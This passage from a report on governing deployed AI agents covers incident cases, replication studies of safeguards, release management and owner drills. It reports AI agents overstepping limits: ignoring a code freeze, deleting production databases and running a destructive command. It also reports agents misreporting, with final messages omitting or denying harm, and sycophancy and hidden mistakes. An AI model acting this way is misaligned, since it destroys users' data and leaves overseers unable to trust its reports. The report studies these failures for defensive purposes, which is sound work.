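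Wang and colleagues' rebuilt version supports this explanation, although it doesn't copy the exact command. The agent's messages to Lemkin named a command that updates a database's design. In the rebuilt version, the agent fixes a bug and then runs tests that recreate one of the tables. When the tests used the live database, current models wiped its records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions. The choice of harness and model may matter too. In six sessions with two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, the agents asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing.

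Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days the company began separating development databases from production ones. It also made restoring easier, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It answers questions about live data from a read-only copy. If someone deletes a production database by mistake, Replit can recover it for up to seven days after the deletion.

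The agent can still affect live data in one way. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database are also made to the production database. If the agent has deleted a column, publishing can delete it from the live data. Replit flags such changes, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for the customer's approval, so the customer now makes the final decision. Separating the databases also doesn't enforce a code freeze, as SaaStr noted at the time. An agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the code, though no longer the live records.

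### Claude Code and the DataTalks.Club servers

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the servers and database behind the DataTalks.Club course platform, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev published a detailed, step-by-step account of the error.

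Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers according to a written plan. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev explains that he wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he put them in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

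Grigorev had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to build new ones. He noticed the long list of new items and stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to identify and delete only those.

While Claude worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed to finish with "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the state file, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them cleanly. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let Claude run the command. It deleted the platform's network, servers and database, including the database's automatic backups.

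Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates but not, by itself, the deletion. If the new state file had stayed in place, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. Grigorev had given an agent credentials that could delete the live platform and its backups, and he let it run a destructive command without first reading the list of what it would delete. He could have made both decisions differently, and he calls the incident his own fault. He had expertise in Terraform, which he teaches in his courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

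He was also lucky that support staff at AWS found a backup he could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick response, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill.

Grigorev then changed several things:

- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands or writes files for it. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.
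- The state file is in shared online storage, so a change of computer can't hide it.
- Extra backups exist outside Terraform, where "terraform destroy" does not reach them.
- Both Terraform and AWS now refuse to delete the database until someone turns off a protection setting.
- Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data.

The nightly check is the most unusual of these. Many organisations have backups, but Grigorev discovered during an emergency that he had never tested the whole process of restoring one. His check tests most of that process and leaves a recent copy he could switch to.

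Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can turn off the deletion protection from the command line. An agent with his full credentials could do so too, so the protection works best if the agent's credentials don't let it change the setting.

Running every command by hand also gives up much of the convenience that led him to use an agent. He might have kept more of it by using a separate AWS account for development, which he was considering for the new website. An agent confined to that account could create and destroy servers without affecting the course platform.

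Both owners misjudged what a command could affect. Lemkin's team assumed live data was in a separate database, and Grigorev assumed his backups would survive the loss of the original. A tool's owner can check such assumptions before launch by listing the most destructive action each credential permits.

### Safeguards tested on rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also used their rebuilt incidents to test safeguards. In the experiment on warnings, they gave each of the five main models the 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm most consistently, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the range of results across the models.

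| What the experimenters changed | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85–98% |
| Added a neutral note after each tool's output | 83–98% |
| Added a note stating the hazard only | 58–82% |
| Repeated the relevant rule in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Named a safe way to do the task | 17–60% |
| Added a note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

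In the Replit case, a note warning the agent that running the tests would delete the production database worked much better than a reminder of the rule. This suggests that many of the agents had failed to connect the action with its result. A neutral note of the same length made little difference, so the improvement came from the warning's content.

The figure of 1 in 40 is for one model only, and a safeguard that still leaves harm in as many as 62% of another model's sessions isn't enough to protect a database. Someone also has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning about it. If the shop's orders team knew enough to attach "this amount is in cents, and paying it as dollars sends a hundred times the price", it could fix the format instead. Warnings are most useful for hazards that an owner knows about but can't yet remove.

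Wang and colleagues also compared two ways for a harness to record that a tool is approved, by name and by hash. If the harness records only the name, the tool still counts as approved after its publisher has altered it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. For approval by hash, the harness computed the hash of the tool's description before every use and compared it with the approved one. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions with approval by name and in none of 16 with approval by hash.

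This check takes little effort and doesn't rely on the model noticing anything, but it shows only that the description hasn't changed. A tool that was malicious when the user approved it would pass. So might the shop's lookup tool after the switch to cents, because the description of its output, "the order total, as a number", was still accurate. The shop therefore still needs its regular lookup of an old order with a known price.

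User confirmation prevented all harm in these tests, across 27 sessions for each of the five models. The user was a simulation that approved only what the task had asked for, so the result describes a reviewer who never gets tired or distracted. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed a much smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any safeguard (94 of 234, or 40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the prompt or that the simulated user declined a step the task needed.

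The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, finished 21 of 27 tasks (78%) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66%) without it. The two groups of sessions covered different replications, so none of these figures isolates the effect of confirmation. They are a reason for an owner to measure task completion with its own agent before requiring approval for everything.

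Human reviewers also tire of repeated prompts. Anthropic addresses this in Claude Code with Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user edits and approves it once. But approval can still fail when a person is watching, as Grigorev's experience shows. He read Claude's reason for running the command and found it convincing. Terraform's list of what it was about to delete would have included the course database, and a similar list had alerted him to the duplicates an hour earlier. Before an irreversible action, a person should see what it will affect, as reported by the tool rather than the model.

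Software can also track where data came from and restrict where it may go. The five models caused no harm under this safeguard either, and GPT-5.6-luna completed 18 of 27 tasks. Wang and colleagues found that checks on the form of an action were generally weaker than confirmation or data tracking.

### Setting limits for the refund agent

An AI agent managing a cryptocurrency wallet once made a unit error like the invented shop's, sending tokens worth about $441,000 instead of a small payment. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, GPT-5.6-luna avoided the mistake in all 60 repeated sessions, while Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, made it. The shop would still be unwise to rely on a better model, because its agent sees nothing that would cast doubt on the amount.

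The payments lead can limit the damage whichever model the shop uses. The refund agent still handles 2,000 requests a day and, after the switch to cents, refunds $4,000 on the average $40 order. The table compares four policies, assuming that the agent grants every request. It also assumes that 2% (another invented figure) of genuine refunds are for more than $200.

| Policy | Overpaid before the error stops | Genuine refunds delayed |
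|---|---|---|
| No limit | About $330,000 an hour | None |
| At most $100,000 a day | $99,000 in about 18 minutes | None on a normal day |
| At most $200 per refund without approval | Nothing on a typical order | About 40 a day |
| Staff approve every refund | Nothing, if they notice the amount | All 2,000 a day |

The daily cap allows 25 refunds of $4,000, and at the usual rate 25 requests arrive in 18 minutes. If the error starts at noon, genuine refunds have already used up $40,000 of the cap, so the agent stops after 15 wrong refunds, or about 11 minutes. Refunds on a normal day total at most $80,000, so the cap delays nobody. On the day after a big sale, 3,000 requests would total $120,000, and about 500 customers would have to wait.

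When the cap takes effect, it also delays refunds to other customers. If the error starts at midnight, the remaining 1,975 customers that day get no refund until someone intervenes. The cap shouldn't reset automatically, because if nobody had found the cause, the agent would overpay another $99,000 the next day. The payment tool should stay paused until the operations director, the only person who may restart the agent, approves it.

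A limit of $200 per refund works sooner, because it stops the first $4,000 payment. On a normal day it sends about 40 genuine refunds to the support staff. At five minutes each, these take three hours and 20 minutes to review, and the customers may have to wait until the next shift. A lower limit would catch smaller errors but delay more people. During the unit error, nearly every request would exceed $200, so the staff would receive about 83 an hour and need seven people to keep up. They would also need to see the original price beside each request, or they might approve some of the $4,000 refunds out of habit.

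Some overpayments would still get through. An order of $2 or less comes back as 200 or less, so the agent could pay up to $200 for it without approval. The limit also wouldn't catch repeated payments. If a fault made the payment tool send every $40 refund twice, each payment would look normal. The daily cap would stop the agent only after 15 hours and $50,000 of overpayments.

The independent check against the original payment, which the hazard analysis already called for, works better than either cap if it counts everything refunded on an order. It would stop the unit error on the first order, whatever the price, and the duplicate payments. It delays a genuine refund only when the payment record is missing. The shop should still keep both caps because the payment record could also be wrong, and a cap on dollars sent does not depend on that record.

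The shop can't reverse a bank transfer, so it needs a chance to cancel one before it is sent. If the payment tool held every refund for two hours, the unit error would put about 167 wrong refunds, worth roughly $670,000, in the queue before the first one left. Someone who noticed in time could cancel them all. Every customer would wait two hours longer, but few would mind if the transfer itself takes a day or more. The delay helps only if someone checks the queue, and the daily cap has to count refunds as they enter it.

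The payment tool should enforce all these limits so that they apply whatever the model does, and the agent's credentials must not allow it to change them. People will sometimes need to change them. For example, the payments lead might raise the daily cap to $150,000 before a sale so that no customer has to wait. The higher cap should expire automatically. If it stayed in place by mistake, the unit error could affect 37 refunds instead of 25 and cost the shop about $147,000.

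## Managing releases, monitoring and incidents

Raising the refund agent's daily cap before a sale changes what the agent can do, even though nobody retrains a model or writes code. Many changes to a deployed system look this routine. One person can make them in a minute, and everyone else may not find out until something goes wrong. The shop has to decide in advance who approves such changes, how to reverse a bad one, and what to do in the first hours after a failure.

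### Which changes need a safety decision

A change needs a safety decision if it could break a safety constraint or an assumption that the shop recorded for one of its connections. For example, a new unit for prices could do this, but a new logo in the customer emails could not. The five kinds of change in the table often need a safety decision, and the shop's ownership chart shows who makes it. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model with each request. The serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that run the model.

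| Change | Example in the invented shop | Who approves it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent moves to the provider's newer model | Agent lead | Safety lead |
| System prompt | A new line tells the model to keep its answers short | Agent lead | Payments lead, safety lead |
| Tool | The lookup tool returns cents | Orders lead | Agent lead, who can disconnect the tool |
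| Configuration | The daily cap rises to $150,000 | Payments lead | Safety lead |
| Serving infrastructure | The model provider moves the model to different chips | The model provider | Nobody at the shop, though the agent lead can stop using the service |

The person who wrote a change shouldn't approve it. If the safety lead objects to a change or to restarting the agent after a pause, it waits until the operations director has answered in writing.

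Changes that only narrow what the agent can do are an exception. Anyone who may pause the agent may also lower a cap or remove a permission immediately. Raising the cap again requires the payments lead's approval. Every change goes into one log, with the time, who made it and how to reverse it.

### How staged release and rollback work

In a staged release, a team first tests a change offline and then applies it to a small share of real requests, often called a canary group. It compares those requests with the rest for a set time, known as a soak period, and widens the release only if the results stay within agreed limits. If they don't, the team rolls back to the previous version, which it has kept ready to run.

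If the shop's orders team had returned prices in cents for only 5% of requests at first, the agent would have overpaid by about $16,500 an hour instead of $330,000. Someone would still have had to compare average refunds to notice the problem, since they would have been a hundred times larger for that 5% (the canary group) than for the other requests. Comparing error counts would not have revealed it, because neither group would have had any errors.

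A small group can miss a rare fault. If a change spoils a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ requests include no spoiled one is $(1-p)^n$. The shop sends 5% of its traffic, or 100 requests a day, through the new version. If the change spoils 0.8% of them, the chance of no spoiled requests on the first day is $0.992^{100}$, or about 45%. The shop needs 373 requests, which takes almost four days, to have a 95% chance of at least one spoiled request, and somebody then has to recognise the bad answer. The owner should therefore base the length of the soak period on the rarest fault that would matter.

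Configuration changes need staged rollouts too. On 14 July 2026, a change to the routing of ChatGPT's web traffic sent far more requests than intended to a small part of the available capacity, and some users couldn't load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes. In its report on the outage, OpenAI (2026) says it is adding limits on how much traffic a staged rollout can shift at once, and previews of what a routing change will affect.

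An automated deployment can also reverse a rollback. Eleven days later, an update that was incompatible with an internal service caused errors in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers. Engineers restored the old configuration within 51 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system stopped their block on the faulty one from working properly. According to OpenAI (2026), an automated deployment then reapplied the faulty configuration and caused a second disruption, about an hour and a half after the first had ended. Whoever orders a rollback should check that the old version is running and that nothing will reinstall the new one.

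Rolling back a change on one side of a connection can cause a new error if the other side has already adapted to it. Suppose the shop's harness team had responded to the change by dividing every price by 100. If the orders team then went back to dollars without telling them, a customer owed $40 would receive 40 cents. The two teams therefore have to rehearse the rollback together. A rollback also doesn't recover money that the agent has already sent.

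Rolling back is still usually quicker than fixing the code, because engineers have to design, test and release a fix while customers wait. Code bugs caused more than a fifth of the severe generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code and 15.2% by rolling back.

Past incidents make good release tests. Wang and colleagues designed their replications so that a model provider can run them on each new version to check for harm that earlier versions avoided. Each audit costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. The shop can do the same on a smaller scale by saving the order that exposed the unit error and running it before every release.

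### OpenAI's update and the testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

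Before launch, the offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it, so it had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against good test results. It launched the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

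The A/B test was a form of staged release, and it failed because it measured whether users liked the model. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a sycophantic model can do well on such a test. The thumbs-up signal in training had the same weakness, so the test was poorly suited to catching the fault that the training had introduced. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

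However, they had no power to hold the release. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the incident, it committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It didn't say who would decide whether to block a launch on these grounds.

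The shop could let a tester's doubt delay a change for two days while the tester and the agent team look for an example that shows the problem. If they find none, the operations director decides whether to release the change and writes down why. Giving every doubtful tester a veto would go too far, because someone will have doubts about almost any release.

OpenAI recovered by applying a quick fix and then a slower one. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

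### xAI's prompt and the review that someone bypassed

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for the replies that Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts on the social network X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the fault, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

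xAI called the change unauthorised. The company already had a review process for prompts, but whoever made the change got round it, as the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* acknowledges. xAI did not name the person responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out, or explain how they had been able to do it.

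This was the second such incident in three months. In February, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, The Decoder reports. Whatever xAI did after that did not stop someone from changing the prompt again, which illustrates why a company needs to close the route used to make an unauthorised change rather than only identify who made it.

A review process controls changes only if the software rejects unreviewed ones. Otherwise it is no stronger than the code freeze at Replit. In the invented shop, the harness would load a system prompt only if a second person had approved that exact text. Every few minutes, a program would compare the hash of the prompt in use with the hash of the approved one. In an emergency, the engineer on call could restore the last approved prompt without a second person's approval, but could not write a new one.

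xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on changes. Publication may deter a quiet change, but outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and by the time they object, the new text may already have produced thousands of replies.

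### Anthropic's faults that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in its serving infrastructure. In spring 2026, users made similar complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to a default setting, a bug and a line in the system prompt. None of the six faults involved a change to a trained model.

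| What went wrong | Kind of change | What users noticed | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Serving infrastructure | Poorer answers, repeatedly for some users | 5 August to 4 September 2025, when the fix began |
| A wrong setting on some of the chips | Serving infrastructure | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
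| New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug | Serving infrastructure | Inconsistent quality | Late August to 12 September 2025 |
| The default amount of reasoning went from high to medium | Configuration | Less intelligent answers | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| A bug kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning | Harness | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
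| A new instruction limited the length of answers | System prompt | Worse code | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

The routing fault of August 2025 shows why these problems were hard to recognise. At first it affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour the share reached 16%. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary-looking change.

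Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to canary groups first. It says the benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the fault appeared. Anthropic's remedies included making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the live service rather than only before a release.

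Those remedies did not prevent the faults of 2026, which arose elsewhere. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's engineers. The instruction to be brief passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect, a 3% drop on one evaluation, only after using a wider set of tests and removing lines from the prompt one at a time. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt and wants more of its staff to use the public version.

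A customer that misdiagnoses a fault can make the problem worse. Suppose the invented shop had rented an affected model in August 2025. Its agent team might have blamed its own prompt, rewritten it and introduced a new fault, while the provider's fault remained. A log of the shop's changes helps, because a decline that starts when the shop has changed nothing probably has an outside cause. The shop can also send the same test requests every day, both through the whole agent and directly to the model. If only the agent's answers get worse, the fault is probably on the shop's side.

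Customers who keep records can sometimes supply evidence that a provider lacks. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent increasingly edited code before studying it. InfoQ (2026) notes that the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, although that account doesn't confirm all of her claims.

### Who notices a failure at Microsoft

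Users also noticed many of Microsoft's failures before its monitors detected them. Chen and colleagues compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services. Mitigation here means ending the effect on customers, even if the cause remains. Durations are given in Microsoft's own unit of time because the company did not allow the researchers to publish the real figures.

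| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among reports from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors found | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigation | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

This is partly because monitors mostly count failures and delays. A fluent but wrong answer causes neither, so users are often the first to report it. Such monitors would not detect the refund agent's overpayments either. Many of Microsoft's monitors had also been adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service.

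How an incident is detected affects which team receives it first. Of the generative AI incidents that people found, 14.3% had to move between teams, compared with about 9% of those that monitors found. An automatic alert usually identifies the service that failed, whereas a customer can only describe what they saw.

That difference is only about five percentage points, so it can't account for most of the extra time. Generative AI incidents also took longer when Chen and colleagues compared only incidents that people had found, or only incidents that monitors had found. Like Microsoft's figures on causes, these are old, so the gap may have narrowed.

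Reports from people were false alarms in 6.6% of cases, compared with 11.0% for alerts from monitors. A company that lets an automatic alert stop its agent therefore has little reason to ignore a customer's phone call.

### The first hours of an incident

The table sets out a procedure for the invented shop, using the change from dollars to cents.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
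| Detect | A customer reports a $4,000 refund on a $40 order | Support staff |
| Stop | The agent stops paying | Support manager, safety lead or platform lead |
| Assign | One person takes charge of the response | Operations director |
| Preserve logs | Someone copies the records and the current settings before anyone changes them | Platform lead |
| Notify suppliers | The payment company holds any transfers it has not yet sent | Payments lead |
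| Correct | The lookup tool returns dollars again, and a test refund comes out right | Orders lead and agent lead |
| Share findings | Everyone who relies on the lookup tool learns what happened | Safety lead |

A malfunctioning agent should be stopped before the problem is assigned to a team, because finding the right team takes time. Suppose the agent has no spending limits, nobody will pause it until they know which part is at fault, and each team needs 30 minutes to investigate and pass the problem on. The agent can keep spending that whole time.

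| Time | What happens | Overpaid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The change to cents takes effect | Nothing |
| 9:30 | A customer's report reaches the support staff, who pass it to the payments team | $165,000 |
| 10:00 | The payments team finds that its tool sent what the harness requested | $330,000 |
| 10:30 | The agent team finds that the harness used the price it received | $495,000 |
| 11:00 | The orders team recognises its own change and reverses it | $660,000 |

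Each 30-minute handover adds about $165,000 to the loss, or roughly 42 wrong refunds, although none of the teams is careless. If the support manager had paused the agent at 9:30, the loss would have stopped at $165,000. A false alarm would have done far less harm, since a half-hour pause delays about 42 customers. The caps on the payment tool would also limit the loss, but the shop shouldn't rely on them alone, because someone may have set one wrongly.

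A deployer can pause an AI system without knowing what went wrong, but may need specialist help to end the incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends that insurers line up technical teams in advance, as they already do for data breaches. Such a team would isolate the agent, return it to a safe state or work around the fault. Few firms offer this service yet, so a small deployer can't count on finding one during an emergency.

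### Waymo and the power to withdraw a service

An outside regulator can also have the authority to stop a company's system. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

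The order covered only California, but days later Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that these were five of the company's 13 operating areas, including Phoenix and Miami. A fault in shared software may not be limited to one state, but a regulator can act only within its borders, so only Waymo could extend the pause to its other markets.

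Both decisions stopped only one kind of driving. The cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and testing with trained specialists would continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A narrow pause is easier to order because it disrupts customers less. The invented shop could stop its agent from paying refunds while still letting it answer questions about deliveries. A stop can also be limited to an area. Under California's new rules, officials responding to an emergency can order driverless cars to leave an area and stay out, and a company whose cars don't comply may lose some or all of its permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

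Waymo's November pause on California's freeways was its second of the year. The two pauses may have had different causes, but a second within months is a reason to be as careful about restarting a service as about stopping it. In the shop, the operations director should restart the agent only when someone can name the cause and show a test that the old version fails and the new one passes.

### Logs and the agent's own account

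An agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in more than half of its harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not recover a database, but he then recovered it.

An account can be inaccurate without being deceptive. The refund agent would report that it had refunded the full price of the order because its information indicated that it had. Someone would find the difference only by comparing the payment tool's record with the original order.

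Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom give the model and its version, the system prompt, the software around the model, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. The shop should log all of these for every request and keep the log where the agent can't alter it. It should also save a copy of any outside web page the agent reads. Trout and colleagues point out that a page containing a prompt injection may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

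A complete log lets an investigator rerun the decision. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned each to the moment before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose again five times. They then repeated the test with one thing changed, such as adding a warning about the hazard or removing the part of the task that asked for the step. In 118 sessions, at least one such change cut the rate of harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, several changes each did. Only 14 sessions looked like slips that the model would seldom repeat. "The model made a mistake" is therefore seldom a sufficient finding. In the shop, an engineer could replay the $4,000 refund with "cents" written beside the amount. If the model then proposed $40, the missing unit would be a cause that the shop could fix.

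Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they hold customers' names, purchases and complaints. Strict privacy controls can slow an investigation, as Anthropic found in 2025, but that doesn't justify giving every engineer access. The shop could keep the logs closed in normal times, let the person in charge of an incident open the relevant ones, and record who reads what.

### Correcting the cause and sharing the findings

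Fixing the wrong cause of an incident leaves the hazard in place. Trout and colleagues warn against reports that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated", because corrupted training data, a hostile message and a badly written system prompt can all produce a false answer, and each needs a different fix. They also want investigators to examine the organisation's decisions, as aviation investigators do, and to check, for example, whether anyone ignored a warning from testing or set an alarm's threshold too high.

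Companies have a reason to keep such findings to themselves, since a frank report may become evidence of negligence in court. Trout and colleagues say this has already happened in cyber insurance, where the results of investigations have sometimes been suppressed because of lawyers' concerns. They favour anonymous reporting to a shared database, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, and changes to the law so that honest reporting doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

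Some developers now publish more voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the company disclosed six such cases that month. Other developers can test their own models for the same behaviour. But a company that runs its own disclosure process chooses what to disclose, so the six published cases are weak evidence of how many occurred.

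The invented shop has less to publish, but several groups need its findings. The customers need to know how to return the money, and the model provider may want to know that its model treated a number with no unit as dollars. The warehouse's software also reads prices from the lookup tool, and nobody has yet checked which unit it expects.

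## Testing whether assigned owners can do their job

A responsibility chart doesn't show whether the people named on it can stop a dangerous system. Someone has to test them by asking them to do part of the job, such as pausing an AI agent on a Sunday night. A board can ask to see the results of these tests, an auditor can run them, and a regulator with the right powers can demand the records.

### How many organisations name owners

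Surveys published in 2026 suggest that many organisations don't yet have a complete chart of owners to test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) covers 445 IT and security professionals surveyed in September and November 2025. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their organisation's agents had a defined owner. In the alliance's January 2026 survey of 228 professionals, 15% were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* In a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 20% of more than 3,400 respondents didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

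The surveys' sponsors all sell related products or services. Zenity, which makes security software for agents, financed the 445-person survey and helped to write the questions. Aembit, another security company, commissioned the January survey, according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026). ISACA offers courses and credentials in AI auditing and security. Some respondents may also be unaware that their firm has assigned an owner, which would make the figures on missing owners too high. Even so, an owner whom the security staff can't name will be hard to find during an incident.

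### Five tests of an owner

The quickest test is for the auditor to pick a connection at random and ask an engineer on each side, separately and without showing them the chart, who owns it. In the invented shop, an orders engineer and an agent engineer should both name the agent lead as the owner of the link between the harness and the lookup tool. If they name different people, it's possible that nobody will act when the prices go wrong. If neither can name anyone, the shop hasn't told the people who need the chart what it says.

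If three of the shop's nine connections have no working owner, an auditor who checks one connection at random has a 33% chance of finding one of the three. Checking three different connections raises the chance of finding at least one to 76%. The auditor should choose them from network logs or a list of active credentials, because the chart leaves out any connection that nobody recorded. Unrecorded systems seem to be common. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about.

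The auditor can then phone an owner at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. A deputy counts only if they have the access and authority to act without waking anyone else. A delay may be due to an old phone number, a missing deputy or an alert that goes to an unread inbox. The agent lead might easily pass the same test on a weekday afternoon, when nearly every owner can be reached.

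In a stop drill, the owner pauses the system. The shop should do this on the live agent at a quiet hour, because a test copy may have different credentials and no queue of payments. It should time the drill until the last payment has left, because payments can continue after someone presses the button. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to reach the support manager, who spends five minutes deciding, and payments continue for another three. During the unit error, those 20 minutes would cost the shop about $110,000 if it had no spending limits. If the manager takes too long to reach, the shop needs a better on-call rota. If the manager hesitates, they probably fear the consequences of stopping the agent, and if payments continue long after the button is pressed, the pause command is probably faulty.

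Most organisations don't seem to run such drills. In ISACA's poll, 12% of respondents said they had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. More than half (56%) didn't know how quickly they could halt a system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour, which would be far too slow for the refund agent during the unit error.

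Tracing a warning takes longer. The auditor asks support staff what has worried them recently, picks one concern and follows it to the point where someone decided what to do about it. Starting from the official list would miss warnings that were never recorded there. Suppose a support worker told a supervisor in the spring that the alerts didn't show how much money was going out. If the supervisor never passed this on, the reporting route failed. If it reached the platform lead, who closed it as "not a bug" without giving a reason, the owner failed to decide about a hazard.

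The trace should also establish what the decision changed. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. In response, the risk department changed core assumptions in the bank's risk model. An auditor who checked only whether the warning had led to action would have marked it as resolved. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

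The remaining test concerns budget and authority. The auditor asks the agent lead when they last refused or delayed a change, and what happened next. The auditor also checks whether the lead can pay for a test environment, and asks them to show that their account can disconnect the lookup tool. If a manager overruled every refusal, or the account lacks the permission, the chart names someone who can't do the job. An owner who has never refused a change may have received only good proposals.

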